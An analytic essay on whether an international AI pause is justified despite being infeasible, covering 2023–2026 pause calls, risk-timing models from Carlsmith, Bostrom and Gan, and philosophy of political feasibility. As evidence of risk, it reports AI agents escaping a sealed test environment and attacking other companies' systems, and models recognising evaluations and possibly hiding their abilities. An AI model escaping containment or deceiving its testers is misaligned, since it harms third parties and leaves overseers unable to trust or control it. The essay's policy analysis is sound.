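# Whether the Infeasibility of an International AI Pause Undermines the Case for Pausing

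## The two positions and what they disagree about

An international AI pause would bind at least the United States and China to halt work on making the most capable AI systems more capable. Its supporters argue that the companies building these systems do not yet know how to keep them under control and need time to find out. Some opponents think the danger is imaginary. Others accept the danger but argue that a pause will not happen, because no world authority can order one and the leading states will not agree to one. A fair number of people believe that a pause would be justified but will not happen. It is not obvious whether they should conclude that a policy no government will adopt isn't worth arguing for, or that it is still the right policy and governments are wrong to refuse it.

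### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do this work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. A pause is a halt to making frontier AI more capable, for a fixed time or until developers meet some safety condition. A slowdown reduces the pace of frontier development without stopping it, and some people who worry about AI prefer it. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, a forum post from September 2026, calls slowing down much more sensible than halting entirely.

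In *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander summarised a debate among people who all thought AI dangerous. They disagreed about what "pause" meant and whether one was possible, but they roughly agreed that governments would ban only the largest models, for instance any trained with more compute than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest. Compute is the specialised chips and processing that train and run AI systems. Work on smaller models could continue, perhaps under a regulator, and governments would enforce the ban by tracking the chips. The debaters disagreed widely about how long a pause should last. Some wanted one timed for just before AI becomes dangerous, and others wanted a total stop that might last decades.

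A pause is unilateral when one country or company stops regardless of what its rivals do, and international when it binds at least the United States and China. A conditional commitment falls between the two. It is a promise to pause if named others verifiably do the same, so each party needs a way to check that the others are keeping the bargain. This checking is called verification. "Conditional pause" can also mean a pause triggered by a finding about the AI rather than by what a rival has promised. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper, proposes a scheme of this kind, in which AI developers stop when tests reveal a dangerous capability in a model.

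### Why some people want a pause

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is writing for himself, sets out the basic argument in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Safety research takes time, and if developers don't have enough time at each stage to make sure the next stage's systems won't destroy humanity, they will eventually build one that does. The fear is loss of control, meaning that AI systems would pursue goals nobody gave them and people could no longer correct them or switch them off.

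Events in 2026 made the fear more concrete. In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had broken out of a sealed test environment, got online and attacked the systems of at least two other companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults might take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. AI now does a growing share of the work of building the next AI, a loop called recursive self-improvement, and Amodei also worried that this could outpace anyone's ability to understand the results. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI doubted that any lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026).

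### The calls, 2023 to 2026

The first call for a pause to reach a wide public was an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published in March 2023. It asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and Elon Musk was among those who signed. When Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism later hosted the debate that Alexander summarised, the organisers could not find anyone to defend a plain six-month pause. Most people thought that the companies would need longer than that to prepare their next big models. Chips would also keep improving during the pause, so AI might jump forward suddenly when it ended. Looking back in 2026, Amodei judged that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because it would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, since the models were too weak to learn from.

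In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Signing it was easier because it did not call for a halt to AI development.

The October 2025 statement, also from the Future of Life Institute, went further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it "safely and controllably", along with strong public buy-in. More than 32,000 people had signed by the time the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote about it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice. Mowshowitz, who also signed, did not read it as a call to pause at that time, since developers could keep building ordinary AI. The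 policy writer Dean Ball thought the statement was silly. Ball argued that without global coordination, somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, and that a global body strong enough to prevent this might itself be a disaster.

In 2026 the calls started to come from inside the industry. On 4 June Anthropic became, by Axios' account, the first frontier company to ask explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. It wanted the world to "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development (quoted in Internet Governance Project, *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause*, 2026). Its condition, according to Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*, was that the others stop too and that each be able to check that the rest have stopped. In July the nonprofit AI Futures Project released a plan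 to delay superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Later that month employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down should that become necessary. More than 1,200 had signed within a day or so, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI itself agreed that AI might at some point speed up so much that the world would need to pace it, in a statement that Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

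Amodei took up the letter's phrase in September, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, limits on speed that companies in democracies would agree among themselves with government help, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. These steps were meant to slow development, and Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training". He also asked Washington to stop sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

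Neither Beijing nor Washington much liked Amodei's essay, which Chinese critics saw as an attempt to contain China and American critics saw as a gift to it. The essay came out on a Saturday, and *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry had attacked it by Monday. President Trump posted repeatedly on Truth Social that week about who would win, and Leavy (2026) supported him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The White House did later set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and it endorsed steps similar to Amodei's proposal for evaluators.

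*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, included an outline for American legislation, and in it Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". A week later, when asked in effect about a pause that included China, Amodei said the chances of China joining were "very low" but added "but we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026).

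### The objection from infeasibility

A person can think a pause is infeasible without thinking it undesirable, and vice versa. Nora Belrose made both objections separately in *AI pause will likely backfire*, from the 2023 debate. Belrose thought a global pause that achieved its aims was unlikely ever to happen, and that enforcing one would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny, so it would do net harm even if it succeeded. Anyone who accepts the second objection can oppose a pause whether or not it is feasible.

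Another objection is that the risk isn't real. The Internet Governance Project, a group that studies internet policy, responded to Anthropic's June statement partly on those grounds, disputing that self-improving software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful AI. If that is right, a pause would be pointless even if every government agreed to it. Carlsmith assumes for the sake of argument that the risk is real, and the dispute about infeasibility only arises between people who think it is.

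The pure form of the infeasibility objection appears in *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, a forum post from 2026. Its author allows that, depending on the stakes, one could even see a pause as a moral obligation. The trouble is that it is "almost certainly an impossibility", because no rational actor bent on self-preservation would choose to pause, however dangerous it thought superintelligence was. Spelled out, the reasoning runs:

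1. A policy is worth recommending only if there is a worthwhile chance that the people who would have to carry it out will do so.
2. No existing institution can impose an international pause, and the leading states will not agree to one.
3. So nobody should recommend an international pause.

People who accept this usually go on to recommend something smaller. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* argues that governments should give up on stopping AI and instead control its most dangerous uses. The article also raises the question of why any other restraint would hold if nobody can verify what a rival's AI can do. An argument this general can defeat the modest alternatives as well as a pause.

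A defender of the pause can push back in three places, most obviously on the claim about what states will do. The campaign group PauseAI insists in *The Feasibility of a Pause* that a pause is "not impossible", and points to polls in which almost 70 per cent of respondents support one. That is thin evidence, since respondents give up nothing by favouring a pause and their answers bind no government. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a better case in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They treat it as an open question whether world leaders will come to believe in the danger, but think that stopping would be realistic if they did. Carlsmith is more pessimistic and calls the unlikelihood of serious restraint the "most salient objection" to working for it. Even so, he thinks people focus too much on today's politics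 and forget how far political will, the readiness of those in power to accept a policy's downsides, could shift once AI starts changing daily life. Few of these defenders think a pause would be easy. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, wants one as soon as possible but says that international coordination will be hard.

Another objection is to the rule that a recommendation needs a worthwhile chance of success. How large that chance must be depends on the stakes. A doctor may sensibly recommend an operation that works one time in twenty if the patient will otherwise die, but not for a sore knee. A recommendation can also do some good even if governments reject it. In the debate over the October 2025 statement, Alexander defended vague declarations, arguing that they let people see how many others share their concern, after which somebody can draw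 up a plan. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, signed the statement while acknowledging that it was not a detailed policy proposal. The physicist Max Tegmark compared it to calls for a ban on child labour, which came before anyone had settled what counted as a child or as labour. Ball replied that child labour rules are far easier to put into practice. That seems true, but the dispute is roughly about whether such practical difficulty weakens the case for a recommendation.

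Even if both premises are true, the conclusion is only that nobody should recommend an international pause. It doesn't follow that a pause would be a mistake if it happened, that the states refusing one are blameless, or that nobody should recommend preparing for one. Carlsmith talks of "building the brakes", by which he means getting the world into a position to stop later if the evidence gets worse. Someone could support that while thinking a treaty is hopeless this year.

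### Four claims about pausing

People often talk past each other on this subject. After the 2023 debate, David Manheim, one of the participants, concluded that many opponents were against something other than what the supporters had in mind. Alexander made the same complaint in a 2026 comic dialogue, Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, in which a supporter proposes a mutual agreement with China and an opponent keeps shouting that America cannot pause alone. The dialogue is hardly fair to the opponent, who never gets a good argument, but its quotations are real. PauseAI says it is "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty", and Yudkowsky writes that the goal is not for one country to stop and fall behind.

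At least four claims are in play, and a person can accept some of them and reject others.

The evaluative claim is that a pause would be the best response to the evidence if everyone complied. A researcher who says the world would be safer if every lab stopped for three years, but has no idea how to bring that about, is making this claim. Infeasibility barely weakens it, because the claim already assumes that everyone complies. A critic would have to show that the risk is smaller than the researcher thinks, or that a three-year delay would do more harm.

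The joint duty is the claim that the relevant states, taken together, ought to pause. Suppose two countries share a river and both are poisoning it. Most people would say that the two ought to stop, even if each is certain that the other won't. Someone who says the same about the United States and China and their AI companies is asserting the joint duty. Whether infeasibility cancels this duty depends on whether "ought" requires feasibility, and on whether a pause counts as infeasible when the main obstacle is that the parties don't want one.

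The advocacy claim is that people with a public voice should call for a pause. A professor deciding whether to sign an open letter may believe that a pause would be best and that the two governments owe the world one, yet decline because she expects the letter to achieve nothing or to use up goodwill that a more modest law will need. She may also sign without expecting either government to listen. The numbered objection is directed at the advocacy claim, for which the odds of success clearly matter, but so do the effects of asking.

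The unilateral claim is that one actor should pause even if others do not. For example, Anthropic would stop training stronger models next month while OpenAI and the Chinese companies carry on. Anthropic could do this simply by deciding to, but the pause may have no benefit since, as Carlsmith says, whoever stays in the race goes on posing the danger that the company dropped out to avoid. The less likely the others are to follow, the less a lone pause can achieve by example. A company might still stop because it refuses to be the one that destroys humanity, even if it expects somebody else to do it anyway, and that reason does not depend on anyone following.

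## Whether a pause would be proportionate to the evidence

The evaluative claim is about an imagined case in which everyone complies. The United States, China and all their companies stop making frontier AI more capable on the same day, nobody cheats, and work resumes when it should. The usual test of the claim is whether a pause would be "proportionate". That word has two meanings, and under one of them the answer depends on whether a pause is feasible.

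### Two meanings of "proportionate"

In everyday use, a response is proportionate when it matches the size and likelihood of the harm. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Almost anyone would refuse, although the same people accept a far smaller chance of death every time they cross a street.

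Lawyers use "proportionate" in a more definite sense. ACA-Europe's *Proportionality*, a glossary entry from an association of European administrative courts, sets out a three-step test. The measure must be suitable for achieving its aim, there must be no less drastic measure available, and the benefit must exceed the harm. *Principle of Proportionality*, an entry in a Max Planck encyclopedia, quotes a 1989 case in which the European Court of Justice applied much the same test to charges on businesses.

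Suitability is partly a matter of whether the measure would work. A pause that China ignored would protect nobody from a Chinese superintelligence, so a judge could reject it at the first step without ever weighing the danger of AI against the cost of stopping. A critic who calls a pause disproportionate may therefore mean only that it is infeasible, while a supporter who calls it proportionate is talking about the size of the danger. Both could be right. (Courts normally review measures that a government has already adopted, so even the legal test covers only whether a pause would work once in force. Whether anyone would sign up to one is a further problem.)

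Full compliance would rule out cheating, but a pause's suitability also depends on whether the extra time would make AI safer. If researchers learned nothing during a three-year pause, the world would face the same danger three years later. Much of the debate over the evaluative claim is about how much they would learn.

### The case for waiting several years

Carlsmith works at Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to stop. He asks what a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would do, imagining restraint that works on everyone, starts and ends for good reasons, and does no harm beyond the delay itself. His best guess is that such a civilisation would delay superintelligence for several years while learning how to make it safe.

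Even this ideal pause would delay safe superintelligence, which might cure most diseases and help prevent wars and engineered pandemics. Each year of delay would therefore bring deaths that it could have prevented, and another chance for humanity to destroy itself by some other means. Carlsmith puts the deaths at about 0.75 per cent of the world's population a year, since roughly 60 million of 8 billion people die annually. He puts the risk of self-destruction at 0.1 per cent a year, or about 10 per cent over a century, rounding up from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of around 6 per cent for dangers other than AI.

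The test follows from these two numbers if we assume, generously to those who want to hurry, that safe superintelligence would remove both risks entirely. Another year of delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by at least some threshold between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The threshold depends on whose lives count. Someone who cares only about people now alive should set it at about 0.75 points, because about 0.75% of them die each year. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's long future should set it nearer 0.1 points, since ordinary deaths, however terrible, don't end the human race.

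Suppose, for example, that the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent today and that each year of safety research halves it. The first year of a pause cuts the risk by 10 percentage points, the second by 5, and the following years by 2.5, 1.25, 0.63, 0.31, 0.16 and 0.08. With the bar at 0.75 points, the pause should end after four years, when the remaining risk is 1.25 per cent, because a fifth year would cut it by only 0.63 points. With the bar at 0.1, the pause should end after seven years, when the remaining risk is about 0.16 per cent.

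With slower research, the pause would last longer and end with more risk remaining. If each year removed only a tenth of the remaining risk, the first year would cut the risk by 2 percentage points, and each later year by a little less. The pause would then end after ten years under the higher bar, with a risk of about 7 per cent remaining, or after 29 years under the lower bar, with a little under 1 per cent.

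The test also counts against some supporters of a pause. Carlsmith complains that they sometimes talk as though stopping would be worthwhile even at a risk of 1 per cent or less, however slowly safety research was going. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and research halves it every year, the first year of a pause lowers it by half a percentage point. That is too little for someone who counts only the living, while someone who requires a reduction of at least 0.1 points a year would support a three-year pause. Carlsmith has a similar complaint about people who would lift a pause only after a formal proof of safety or near-unanimity. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence demands broad scientific consensus, which could become a similar standard, depending on how "broad" is interpreted. In the example, the risk never reaches zero, so anyone who insisted on zero risk would never lift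 the pause.

Several things could change how much AI risk would justify a pause. If existing AI tools lowered the death rate during the pause, waiting would do less harm. If those tools made biological weapons easier to build, waiting would do more harm, and Carlsmith says the possibility of a more dangerous world is his biggest doubt about his conclusion. He also admits that the thought experiment is a little odd. A civilisation wise enough to stop AI together would presumably have acted on pandemics and nuclear weapons too, so it could safely wait longer than we can.

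The year-by-year test works only when the gains come early and then shrink. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people of present intelligence can solve the problem, and want to use a pause to make some humans cleverer first. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade. Suppose it took 15 years, left the risk at 90 per cent until the end, and then cut it to 10. The test would end the pause after the first year, even though the whole pause would cut the risk by an average of more than 5 percentage points a year, far above either bar. A plan with a distant payoff therefore has to be judged as a whole, but nobody can tell in year six whether the payoff is coming.

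### The case for a short wait

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make people worry about AI, so some of his readers were surprised when Bostrom (2026) defended taking large risks to get superintelligence soon. That paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people now alive. It compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, whereas critics of AI often compare it to Russian roulette. The operation may kill the patient, but so will the disease if it is left untreated. Likewise, 170,000 people already die every day without superintelligence.

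His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence ended ageing, so that everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching raises average life expectancy if the chance of survival times 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk of extinction below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life expectancy, that threshold would drop to 33 per cent.

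Hardly anyone proposes never building it, so the more useful model lets people wait. Bostrom assumes a constant yearly death rate before launch, m₀, and a much lower one afterwards, m₁. The chance that a launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r as safety research goes on. If launch comes after t years, the expected number of years a person has left is:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

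The first term is the time people can expect to live before launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at launch, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the long life that follows. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best launch date, and after some rearranging it comes down to a simple rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

The starting risk, p₀, does not appear in this rule. It affects how long the wait is but not how much risk is acceptable at launch. This is the main reason even a very high starting risk may justify only a short delay. If research halves the risk every year, the rule sets the launch threshold at about 3.4 per cent. Reaching that level takes just under four years from 50 per cent and just under five from 99 per cent.

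Very slow safety research also favours an early launch, because waiting lowers the risk too little to make up for the people who die in the meantime. Suppose the risk is 50 per cent and falls by a hundredth of itself each year. Waiting a year then lowers it by half a percentage point. On Bostrom's figures, 2.5 per cent of people die in that year, and an immediate launch would have saved half of them, or 1.25 per cent. People now alive therefore do better with an immediate launch. The longest waits are justified when research is slow but still lowers the risk fast enough to outweigh those deaths.

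A lot depends on the annual death rate of 2.5 per cent. It would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number, and Carlsmith thinks it is too high by enough to matter. Bostrom chose the constant death rate that gives the average person 40 more years of life. Real death rates rise with age, so fewer people alive today will die in the next few years than the model assumes, and more will die later. Carlsmith's 0.75 per cent is therefore more accurate for a pause of a few years, but Bostrom's figure becomes more reasonable for one lasting several decades.

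The table applies the same formula to three yearly rates. The last column is for civilisation rather than a person, and uses a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of destruction, which superintelligence would remove.

| Starting risk | Share of risk removed each year | Wait at 2.5% | Wait at 0.75% | Wait at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | none | none | 16 years |
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 2.4 years | 5.1 years |
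| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11 years | 29 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years | 7.1 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 20 years | 38 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.7 years | 8.4 years |

With a starting risk of 20 per cent and slow progress, changing the death rate alone lengthens the best wait from eight months to eleven years. Other inputs matter as much. When the risk started at 50 per cent and fell by a hundredth a year, the best course was to launch at once. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* change that to a wait of 29 years if people value future years 3 per cent less for each year they lie ahead, and back to an immediate launch if life after superintelligence is also twice as good. I wouldn't put much weight on any single number from the slow cases. When research halves the risk every year, nearly every version gives a wait of a few years for starting risks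 of 20 per cent and up, which is roughly what Carlsmith wanted too.

### When to stop

Bostrom is open to a pause but thinks the best time for one is late, after developers have a system capable of full human-level work and before they release it widely. Researchers could then study that system directly and use its abilities to help them, instead of guessing from weaker models. He expects rapid progress in the first weeks and months, then diminishing returns, so he thinks the pause should last months or a few years. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, and that his models don't amount to a policy.

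This argument is more awkward for most people who want a pause now than the one about death rates. They could lose the argument about timing and still be right that a pause would be proportionate at some point.

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives a reason to end a pause earlier. Bostrom's main models put all the danger from AI at the moment of launch. Gan separates the danger of moving to a stronger AI model from the danger of running any model at all. A pause, while it lasts, removes only the first danger. A month of pausing is therefore worthwhile only when the safety knowledge it adds, multiplied by the danger still ahead, exceeds the danger of running existing models for that month.

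Gan applies this to a scenario from the AI Futures Project, in which AI goes from automating all software engineering to beating the top experts at almost everything in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe during those months. A one-year pause at the start of that period, with computing power moved from capability research to safety research, cuts the chance to 15 per cent, and no later start does better. By about month 16 an ordinary pause does more harm than good, because the existing model is already so dangerous and new knowledge can prevent so little further danger. Bostrom's late pause does better only in special conditions. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, and half of what researchers learn early on goes out of date, the best time to start moves to month nine, but the gain over starting at once is only about 3 percentage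 points.

These results follow from the AI Futures Project's guesses and the model's structure, and Gan says they are not estimates. Still, it seems to me that a pause that begins when a dangerous system already exists depends on keeping that system contained throughout. The OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment in July are an example of how containment can fail.

The value of a pause also depends on how developers use the time. In Gan's scenario, if the companies stopped all research and gave their computing power to paying customers, they would learn about safety at half the usual speed. Carlsmith says human safety researchers are few and slow, so he wants a pause to leave room for AI systems to do much of the research. A total shutdown would be simpler to describe and perhaps safer at first, but it might lead to less progress on safety per year.

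### Who counts

The most common reply to Bostrom is that he left out everyone who hasn't been born. Carlsmith thinks that ignoring future people when the future of humanity is at stake would be "a morally glaring omission". The table shows how much this matters, since moving from the middle column to the last adds three to 18 years to the wait. Bostrom notes that his own 2003 work showed that even very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they made extinction less likely, and he says he is leaving that side of the question for later.

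That did not satisfy Häggström, who in *Full speed ahead!* holds Bostrom responsible for what he chose to study first. He also doubts that the paper describes the interests of the living well. He thinks most people would not accept a serious chance of everybody dying in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000, and that they care about what happens after they die. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that the risk figure in the simple model could stand for the share of humanity expected to die. Under that reading, the model would justify killing 97 people in every hundred so that the other three could live for 1,400 years. I can't imagine many people agreeing to that, whatever their view on future generations.

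Still, it can be reasonable to leave out the unborn. Governments spend far more on living citizens than on people who might exist in a thousand years, and many philosophers doubt that a person who never comes into existence has lost anything. Even if those philosophers are right, there is still a case for a pause, because people now alive would gain from waiting about four years, given the realistic death rate, fast research and a starting risk of 20 per cent.

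Häggström raises the separate objection that AI companies need democratic consent before taking a risk like this on everyone's behalf, though he accepts that giving every person on Earth a veto would stop almost any large project. In his later reply to Bostrom, he asks for a solid majority of the world's population. But a pause would also be imposed on people who haven't agreed to it. As Bostrom points out, the old and the sick have the most to lose from a delay, and a healthy majority could easily outvote them. I think consent counts more heavily against the gamble because people who wanted to wait can't undo an extinction, though a four-year pause would also be irreversible for someone with two years to live.

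### How large is the risk?

Estimates differ widely. Of the three that Gan collects, the AI Futures Project's 75 per cent is for a full-speed rush to AI that outperforms the top experts. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave 25 per cent in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and median answers in surveys of AI researchers range from 5 to 10 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain of disaster if anybody builds superintelligence with present methods, while the Internet Governance Project doubts that any such danger exists. These people aren't all answering the same question, and nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction.

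The OpenAI break-out in July gives some support to those who are worried. Häggström also points to growing evidence, some of it from Anthropic's own research, that today's models are starting to understand their own situation, which may lead a more capable system to hide what it can do. Developers test models for dangerous abilities before release, and these tests are one of the main sources of reassurance, but the results mean little if a model can recognise a test and is inclined to cheat on it. Häggström calls this procedure largely circular, since the testers have to assume the honesty they want to establish.

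None of this shows that a stronger system would kill everyone. Getting out of a test environment falls far short of taking over the world, and a model that knows it is in a test may behave well outside one. Amodei argued early in 2026, in a passage that Häggström quotes, that outsiders underestimate "how easy it is for clean-sounding stories to end up being wrong". Häggström replied that Amodei should explain which step in the story is wrong. Amodei's warning in September about swarms of faulty agents suggests much more worry than the earlier passage does. The year's evidence should probably make people take loss of control more seriously, but I don't see how anyone could turn it into a percentage.

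The size of the starting risk may matter less than people expect if safety research is fast. Suppose, as before, that each year of a pause must cut the risk by at least 0.75 percentage points to be justified. If research halves the risk annually, a starting risk of 5 per cent justifies a pause of two years, 10 per cent justifies three, 25 per cent five, and 75 per cent six. Estimates of the risk that differ fifteenfold therefore justify pauses that differ by only four years. The starting risk matters much more if research is slow. If research removes only a tenth of the remaining risk each year, 5 per cent justifies no pause, 10 per cent justifies three years, 25 per cent 12, and 75 per cent 22.

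The speed of safety research is even harder to estimate than the danger. As Gan says, nobody has measured how much protection a month of it provides. The AI Futures Project guesses that strict safety rules would lower its 75 per cent estimate to about 40. Gan treats those rules as a year's pause and calculates that, to produce that drop, research would have to remove about 8 per cent of the remaining danger every month, or nearly two-thirds in a year. That is faster than halving the danger in a year, but the figure depends on one group's guess and one economist's assumptions.

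Somebody who doesn't want to estimate anything might prefer a fixed limit. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that each person name the highest risk of extinction they would accept for the benefits of AI, and puts his own at 2 per cent. Häggström accepts the idea but warns against applying it to each product separately. If every new model carried a 2 per cent chance of causing human extinction, extinction would be more likely than not after about 35 models. A fixed limit also ignores how quickly waiting would reduce the risk.

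### What the claim needs

Assuming full compliance, I think the evaluative claim is more likely true than not. It doesn't depend on near-certain doom or on counting the unborn. A risk of 5 or 10 per cent is enough if researchers can remove a good part of it each year, and at the slower rate 10 per cent is still just enough for someone who counts only the living. The claim would fail if the risk were very small, or if research made almost no difference however long it continued. It also requires that someone be able to end the pause once research stops reducing the risk.

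That argument supports a pause of a few years, but not a ban without an end date. It also doesn't show that the pause should begin today, since Bostrom may be right that researchers would learn much more from a stronger system. A slowdown might also protect people nearly as well as a pause. If slower development with more safety research gave the same protection, a full stop would fail the second step of the legal test because it would be more drastic than necessary. Gan's distinction gives one reason to doubt that a slowdown would protect people as well. Slowing down spreads the same dangerous steps over more months and leaves each dangerous model running for longer, so it helps only if researchers learn enough in the extra time to offset the longer exposure.

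## What "infeasible" means, and whether "ought" implies "feasible"

The evaluative claim assumes full compliance, but someone who asserts the joint duty cannot assume it, because she is saying that the actual governments of the United States and China, which distrust each other, ought to pause together. According to an old principle in ethics, nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. If a pause is infeasible, then, the two governments seem to have no duty to pause. But people call plans infeasible for several reasons, and many of those reasons fall well short of showing that a plan is impossible.

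### Unlikely, expensive and infeasible

Roughly, something is feasible if people could actually bring it about, as Gilabert and Lawford-Smith put it in *Political Feasibility*. Something feasible may still be very unlikely, so feasibility can't simply be probability. The philosopher Nicholas Southwood makes this point in *The feasibility issue* with the example of Australia, which will almost certainly never invade Tuvalu, a tiny Pacific country, though nobody doubts that it could.

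Some philosophers define the feasible as whatever people can achieve without undue sacrifice. Southwood thinks this confuses whether people can carry out a plan with how much they would have to sacrifice. Deliberating about an infeasible plan is pointless, but a plan that demands enormous sacrifice may deserve thought because the alternatives are worse. Governments could impose an AI pause, for example, even if it halved the value of the big AI companies.

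He also describes a mistake he calls substantive slippage, in which people reject a plan because some more comfortable version of it is infeasible. For example, they decide that a carbon-neutral economy is infeasible when they only have grounds to say this about one without higher petrol prices. People can make the same mistake about an AI pause. A pause that preserves America's lead, lets no inspector into a data centre and costs investors nothing may well be infeasible, but one that drops some of those conditions might not be.

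In 2007 Southwood and Geoffrey Brennan proposed that an outcome is feasible for a group of people if they would be reasonably likely to bring it about by trying. Several later writers have refined this definition. By this standard, it is feasible for Australia to resettle refugees within its borders instead of processing them offshore, no matter how opposed it is to trying. Wiping out recreational drug use is not feasible, because Australia would fail however hard it tried.

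### Feasible for whom

Lawford-Smith's *Understanding Political Feasibility* (2012) divides the obstacles to an outcome into hard and soft constraints. A hard constraint rules the outcome out. No government can give every citizen more than the average income, because that is a contradiction, and nobody can break a law of physics. Some hard constraints are temporary, such as the absolute limit of a builder's budget. Others are specific to one person, as when someone who speaks only English cannot give a speech in Portuguese tonight. Soft constraints, such as economic systems, political institutions and culture, make success less likely without ruling it out, and people can weaken them over time.

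She then measures feasibility in two ways. One is all-or-nothing: an outcome is feasible if some agent has an available action that gives it any chance at all. Few political proposals fail that test, so she prefers a measure that comes in degrees:

SF(O) = P(O | max A)

SF(O) is the feasibility of an outcome O, and the right-hand side is the probability of O if the agent takes the best available action for bringing it about. Since the formula assumes that the agent acts, the agent's own reluctance never lowers the score. Lawford-Smith wants it this way because people shouldn't escape a duty just by being unwilling to fulfil it. Other people's reluctance does lower the score, because the agent cannot remove it just by deciding to. For example, it is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let North Koreans leave their country, but not very feasible for Australia to take them in, because Kim would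 have to let them out first.

An international pause therefore has no single degree of feasibility. Suppose, using invented numbers, that if Washington and Beijing both tried in good faith, they would have a 60 per cent chance of setting up a pause that lasts three years. If Washington made its best offer, there would be a 10 per cent chance that Beijing responded in good faith. An American pressure group's best campaign would have a 5 per cent chance of getting Washington to make that offer. The feasibility of the pause is then 60 per cent for the two governments together, 6 per cent for Washington and 0.3 per cent for the pressure group. Yudkowsky and Soares, who think stopping would be realistic if world leaders came to believe in the danger, have something like the 60 per cent in mind. Someone who calls a pause hopeless may be thinking of the 0.3 per cent, and could agree with Yudkowsky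 and Soares about every fact.

The obstacles to a pause are neither logical nor physical, since chips can easily be left idle. The table sorts the main obstacles by kind and does not show how serious each one currently is.

| Obstacle | Kind of constraint | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors lack a reliable way to detect secret training | Hard for the time being, if no existing method is good enough | Research on verification |
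| No world authority can order states to stop | Soft, since states can make agreements without one | New institutions, or a treaty that does without them |
| Each government distrusts the other | Soft | Inspections, or smaller agreements first |
| A government does not want to stop | None for that government, soft for everyone else | Elections, accidents, persuasion |
| A later leader might pull out | Soft, and a threat to keeping a pause more than to starting one | Penalties for leaving |

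Reaching an agreement and keeping it are separate problems. Lawford-Smith counts an action as a means to an outcome only if the outcome would be more or less stable, so the length of a pause affects how feasible it is. Suppose the two governments were certain to sign, but each year there was a 20 per cent chance that one of them would leave. A three-year pause would then have a 51 per cent chance of lasting, and a ten-year pause about 11 per cent. A pause of a decade or more, which Yudkowsky and Soares may need for their plan, is therefore much less feasible than the pause of several years that Carlsmith has in mind, even with the same two governments.

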